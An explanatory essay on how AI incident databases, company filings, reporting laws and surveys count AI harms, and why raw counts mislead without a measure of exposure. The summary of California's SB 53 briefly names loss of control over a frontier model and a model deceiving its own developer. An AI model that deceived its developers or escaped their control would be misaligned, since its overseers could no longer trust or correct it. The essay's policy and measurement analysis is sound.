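The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, depends on people who send in reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors read a news article about a harm and pass it on, and human editors decide whether it belongs. An entry needs only an alleged harm, or a near harm, in which an AI system played some part. The editors do not rule on whether every claim is true (Atherton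 and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that draws on news articles and needs no volunteers. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify the thousand or so daily events that involve AI as "incidents" if AI led to harm or "hazards" if it plausibly could, and discard the rest.

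The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also takes submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues report that it counts sudden events that become public and amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, whether they cause harm or only could.

| Database | Who finds the cases | Treatment of near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors, checked by editors | Counts them as incidents |
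| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | Lists them separately, as hazards |
| AIAAIC Repository | Members of the public and the repository's staff | Counts them as incidents |

Suppose a colleague had noticed the mistake in Ruth's file an hour before her payment was due, and a local newspaper had written about it. The AI Incident Database could list the case as an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. A model that wrongly suspends dozens of people every week for years is harder to classify, because it has no single moment of failure. Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem whether a fault that recurs, or that one model spreads over many people, counts as one incident or many. In July 2026 the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake because its automated moderation misjudged harmless images. The AI Incident Database recorded all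 of these bans in one entry, as it does when a single person loses money in a scam.

The OECD's hazards include events that many people would not call near misses. In mid-September 2026, its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a warning from China's spy chief, a United Nations appeal for regulation and a theoretical study that compared language models to a virus. Mengesha and colleagues found that 5,312 of the 14,530 entries then in the monitor were hazards. Counting every entry as a harm would have overstated the number of harms by more than half.

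### What the totals contain

The most quoted figure comes from Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. It reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. These totals are not final, because editors keep adding older cases. The OECD's monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026. The OECD reports that its monitor held about 19,500 incidents and hazards by the start of December, roughly 1,900 more than in mid-September. But it also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI. Journalists are writing far more about AI, so some of the rise in recorded incidents may come from having more reporters on the subject.

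Many of these incidents involve misuse. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to classify every entry in the AI Incident Database, and they report that it tagged about half as intentional. Fraud and other malicious use is the largest category, and making deepfake videos is the most common purpose of the systems involved. The one-half share covers the whole database since it began, so it does not measure how much of the increase between 2024 and 2025 came from misuse.

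*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries that editors added in May, June and July 2026 into ten groups. Scams, political manipulation and sexual imagery account for 64 of them, or 43%, and most of those involve someone who meant to deceive or hurt. Errors in court filings, news articles and official documents account for 19. Only eight entries concern civil rights and decisions by public bodies and other institutions, and five concern jobs, prices and profiling. These 13 entries cover the harms that inquiries, audits and population studies have documented in most detail, but they make up less than a tenth of the total.

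Atherton, who edits the database, warns against reading such clusters as frequencies. At least 15 of the 148 entries come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around its election and searched back through the local press to see what foreign media had missed. If he had chosen Slovenia or Uruguay, the batch would have looked different. Entries can also arrive years late. One wrongful arrest in June 2021, which followed a face recognition match, entered the database in 2026.

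The OECD's software, by contrast, can count one event several times. It groups articles about an event for only four days, so a later article is likely to start a new entry. A death, the family's lawsuit and the eventual settlement can therefore appear as separate incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched a copy of the monitor's US records for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

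### What researchers found by reading the cases

The databases are more useful for learning what kinds of harm occur than for counting them. In a 2024 study, Lee and colleagues compared 321 privacy incidents from the AIAAIC Repository with a list of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove drew up in 2006, long before modern AI. They identified 12 risks that AI creates or makes worse.

| Where the risk arises | Risks |
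|---|---|
| Collecting data | Surveillance |
| Processing data | Identification; aggregation (combining scattered facts to infer new ones); phrenology and physiognomy (guessing character from appearance); secondary use; exclusion (keeping people from knowing or controlling what happens to their data); insecurity |
| Spreading data | Exposure of intimate matters; distortion (spreading falsehoods about someone); disclosure; increased accessibility |
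| Entering private life | Intrusion |

Eleven of these come from Solove's list. The addition is phrenology and physiognomy, named after the discredited sciences of reading character from the skull and the face. It covers software that supposedly infers traits such as sexual orientation or criminal tendencies from a photograph. The list also shows how much "privacy" includes. A filter that stops a model from repeating its training data would not have prevented the distortion in ChatGPT's false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, or the identification of anonymous forum users by an agent.

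Hadan and colleagues (2025) examined what caused 202 privacy and ethical incidents and who reported them. Many came from poor decisions by organisations and from failures to follow the law. The systems' developers and users seldom reported the incidents, and few cases led to legal action or a correction. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they coded 1,331 incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Harm appeared more often alongside misuse, poor governance and unsuitable settings than alongside defects in a model. In one case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. This ordinary error became serious because armed police arrived and handcuffed a pupil before anyone had checked.

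Reporters can describe a careless decision more easily than a flaw inside a model, so news-based samples may exaggerate organisations' role in the harms. Jiao and colleagues also treat their findings about causes as provisional, because the two people who coded the cases often disagreed about the causes.

Companies say very little about incidents. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared them with 18,229 company filings. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, it checked whether the company had mentioned that type of risk, using a standard list of 24 types.

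In half of the 1,901 cases (950), the company mentioned the relevant type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes of self-driving cars and false answers from chatbots, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and the filings of its parent company, Alphabet, mentioned no such risk. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases.

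These omissions do not show that anyone broke the law. The filings exist to protect investors, so a company has no obvious reason to report a harm there that costs it nothing. Disclosure is also improving. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the comparison counted even a general warning about a type of risk as a match, which favoured companies. It also leaves out most of the organisations involved, including benefits agencies like Ruth's, which have no investors to warn. In about three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents, no company registered with the Commission had supplied or used the system.

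All these studies depend on people or models agreeing about how to classify a case, and severity is the hardest thing to agree on. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated how serious the same ten incidents were for ten kinds of harm, which gave 100 pairs of ratings. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Statisticians conventionally call that level of agreement "fair". Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but the result is a reason to doubt any chart of "severe" AI incidents over time. MIT also found that the best language models matched or exceeded the level of agreement between the experts, but for severity that level was low.

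### Why a count is not a rate

Mengesha and colleagues name six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system and make a record that survives. That record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition. The table applies these filters to the cases of 10,000 people who lost a payment the way Ruth did, using invented percentages.

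| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The claimant realises the suspension was a mistake | 80% | 8,000 |
| Attribution | She learns that a model flagged her claim | 10% | 800 |
| Recording | A complaint or case file documents it | 50% | 400 |
| Disclosure | She or her lawyer tells a reporter or goes to court | 2% | 8 |
| Capture | A contributor or news scanner finds the story | 50% | 4 |
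| Scope | Editors accept it as an AI incident | 75% | 3 |

When a robotaxi hits a cyclist in San Francisco, the incident passes nearly all these filters within a day. Passers-by film it, it is clear that a computer was driving, and journalists compete to cover it. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such events with a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there can afford to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

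The filters can also make an institution look worse for being honest. If the agency in the table began telling claimants that a model had flagged them, the share who could attribute the harm to the model might rise from 10% to 40%. The database would then list 12 cases instead of three, even though the agency had harmed no more people than before.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. The number of recorded incidents is a product of three quantities:

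recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The same incident counts can fit either a fall or a rise in the rate of harm. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year and 30 million in the next, and recorded incidents double from 20 to 40. If the share of harms that gets recorded stays the same, harms per conversation have fallen by a third, so the chatbot has become safer to use, although it harms twice as many people in total. But if journalists lose interest and the recorded share falls from 2% to 0.5%, the number of harms has risen from 1,000 to 8,000, or from 100 to about 267 per million conversations.

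The missing denominator is exposure, the number of people, decisions or conversations where harm could have occurred. To make analysts state it, Mengesha and colleagues propose a four-part question: among a given group (the subject) that faces a given situation (the opportunity), how many suffer a given harm (the risk event) in a given period (the timeframe)? Ruth's agency might ask how many of the housing benefit claimants whose claims the model scores lose a payment each year despite having a correct claim. An analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. If there isn't enough evidence to tell which grew faster, she leaves the trend unclassified.

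Self-driving cars come close to the invented example. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, so the share of those crashes that gets recorded should be high and fairly stable. Companies reported 537 crashes for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of which damaged property rather than people. The cars drove an estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 while the total nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is a rough projection, but it would have to be nearly double the true figure to reverse the result.

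The estimate for chatbots and suicide is much less reliable. OpenAI has published the share of ChatGPT users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning, about 0.15% in a given week, and how often its models respond as intended. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to all US chatbot users. They estimated that such conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. These estimates imply that the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, whereas matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12.

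That calculation treats every chatbot like ChatGPT, including the companion apps popular with teenagers, which may well behave worse. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their inputs, they gave a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that both had grown, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive. Even if the rate did fall, 4 million failures would be a great many harmful answers, and almost none of them would appear in a database of news stories.

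They declined to name a trend in wrongful arrests after face recognition matches because nobody publishes how many searches state and local police run. The closest figures they found were fewer than ten documented cases a year and about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years.

### What the law requires companies to report

Aviation and medicine solved part of this problem by making reports compulsory. Two laws now require reports for some AI systems, but both define incidents narrowly.

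The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include systems that decide on benefits or screen job applicants, to report any "serious incident" to national authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an incident qualifies if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. The provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for anything else.

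This duty is one of the rules for high-risk systems that were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The obligations on general-purpose models took effect in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*.

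California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. They must report four kinds of event to the state's emergency services office:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

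The deadline is normally 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition in a law that takes effect in 2027.

SB 53 would not have covered the Dutch benefits model, the cost model that passed over Black patients or any of the wrongful arrests, since none of them involved a frontier model. The AI Act's clause on fundamental rights is broader and could cover a benefits model that discriminates. But a provider has to report an incident only after establishing that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A provider that never ran its own bias tests, as happened in Rotterdam, would have nothing to report.

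Slow or diffuse harms fit these laws even less well. A 15-day deadline works only for an event that someone can date. If pricing software raises rents by 2%, no single day's rent is a serious incident. One applicant's rejection by a system that many employers share isn't one either. The provider may also lack the evidence, because the harm appears only when someone compares many landlords or employers.

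The reports will not add much to public knowledge either, because they go to authorities and neither law requires publication. Mengesha and colleagues therefore expect little new public data from current and planned rules. Publication might help reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings.

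### Asking people directly

Surveys avoid most of the filters, because a person can tell an interviewer about a harm that never reached a journalist. Even harms that victims notice can go largely unreported. Mengesha and colleagues cite US research suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation. Those victims knew they had lost money, and the proportion may well be lower among people who suspect that software treated them unfairly but cannot prove it.

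In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, surveyed 3,513 UK residents. Two-thirds (67%) said they had encountered AI-related harm at least a few times, most commonly false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%). These figures are far higher than a database count of 362 incidents worldwide would suggest, but they can include people who encountered a harm without necessarily suffering one, such as someone who recognised a fake video and scrolled past. Fraud and most deepfakes are also misuse, so the 67% is a poor measure of unintended harm.

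Organisations that use AI give a lower figure. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same share as in 2024. Among those that did, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey used the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. But managers can report only the harms they have noticed, so the Dutch benefits office, for example, would presumably have reported none for years.

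A survey can also show whether the people most exposed to a system's mistakes see it differently from everyone else. In a 2025 study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI in welfare decisions. Participants chose between waiting weeks for a human decision and getting a faster one from an AI that wrongly refused more people. The largest of the three samples, 1,462 people in Britain, had similar numbers of welfare claimants and non-claimants.

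People in general would accept somewhat more errors for a quicker answer, but claimants were less willing to accept AI than non-claimants. Non-claimants overestimated how readily claimants would make this trade, even when offered money for guessing correctly. Claimants were better at guessing what non-claimants wanted.

This matters when an agency uses opinion polls to decide how many errors to tolerate. For example, if 50% of non-claimants and 30% of claimants approve of a new model, and claimants are a tenth of the sample, overall approval is 48%. The published figure barely reflects the claimants' objection. However, the study measured preferences about imagined decisions, so it can't be used to estimate how many claimants an AI system had actually harmed.

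Surveys of this kind miss harms to people who never learn that a system judged them. In the British survey, fewer than one in five respondents had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, far fewer than knew about face recognition in policing. Ruth would know that her payment had stopped, but she would have no reason to mention AI to an interviewer unless the agency had told her about the model. A patient whom a cost model passed over for a programme would not know that the programme existed. Tenants and drivers who pay slightly more because of pricing software would have nothing to report.

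Self-reports can also overcount harms, since people may blame AI for a decision that a human made. Suppose an AI system has wrongly refused 100 people out of 10,000, and 20 of them know it. Of the other 9,900, suppose 2% wrongly believe that AI refused them something. If all 10,000 were surveyed, 218 would say that AI had treated them unfairly, and fewer than one in ten of those would be right. The survey would give a rate of 2.2%, when the true rate is 1%. Most of the reports would be mistaken because wrongful refusals are rare, and the same low base rate problem affects a fraud model's flags.

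An institution that holds the records can better measure how common harms are by re-examining a random sample of its decisions and asking the people it treated wrongly how the mistake affected them. This would include people who never suspected a mistake. It would also provide the number of decisions examined, the denominator that incident counts lack.
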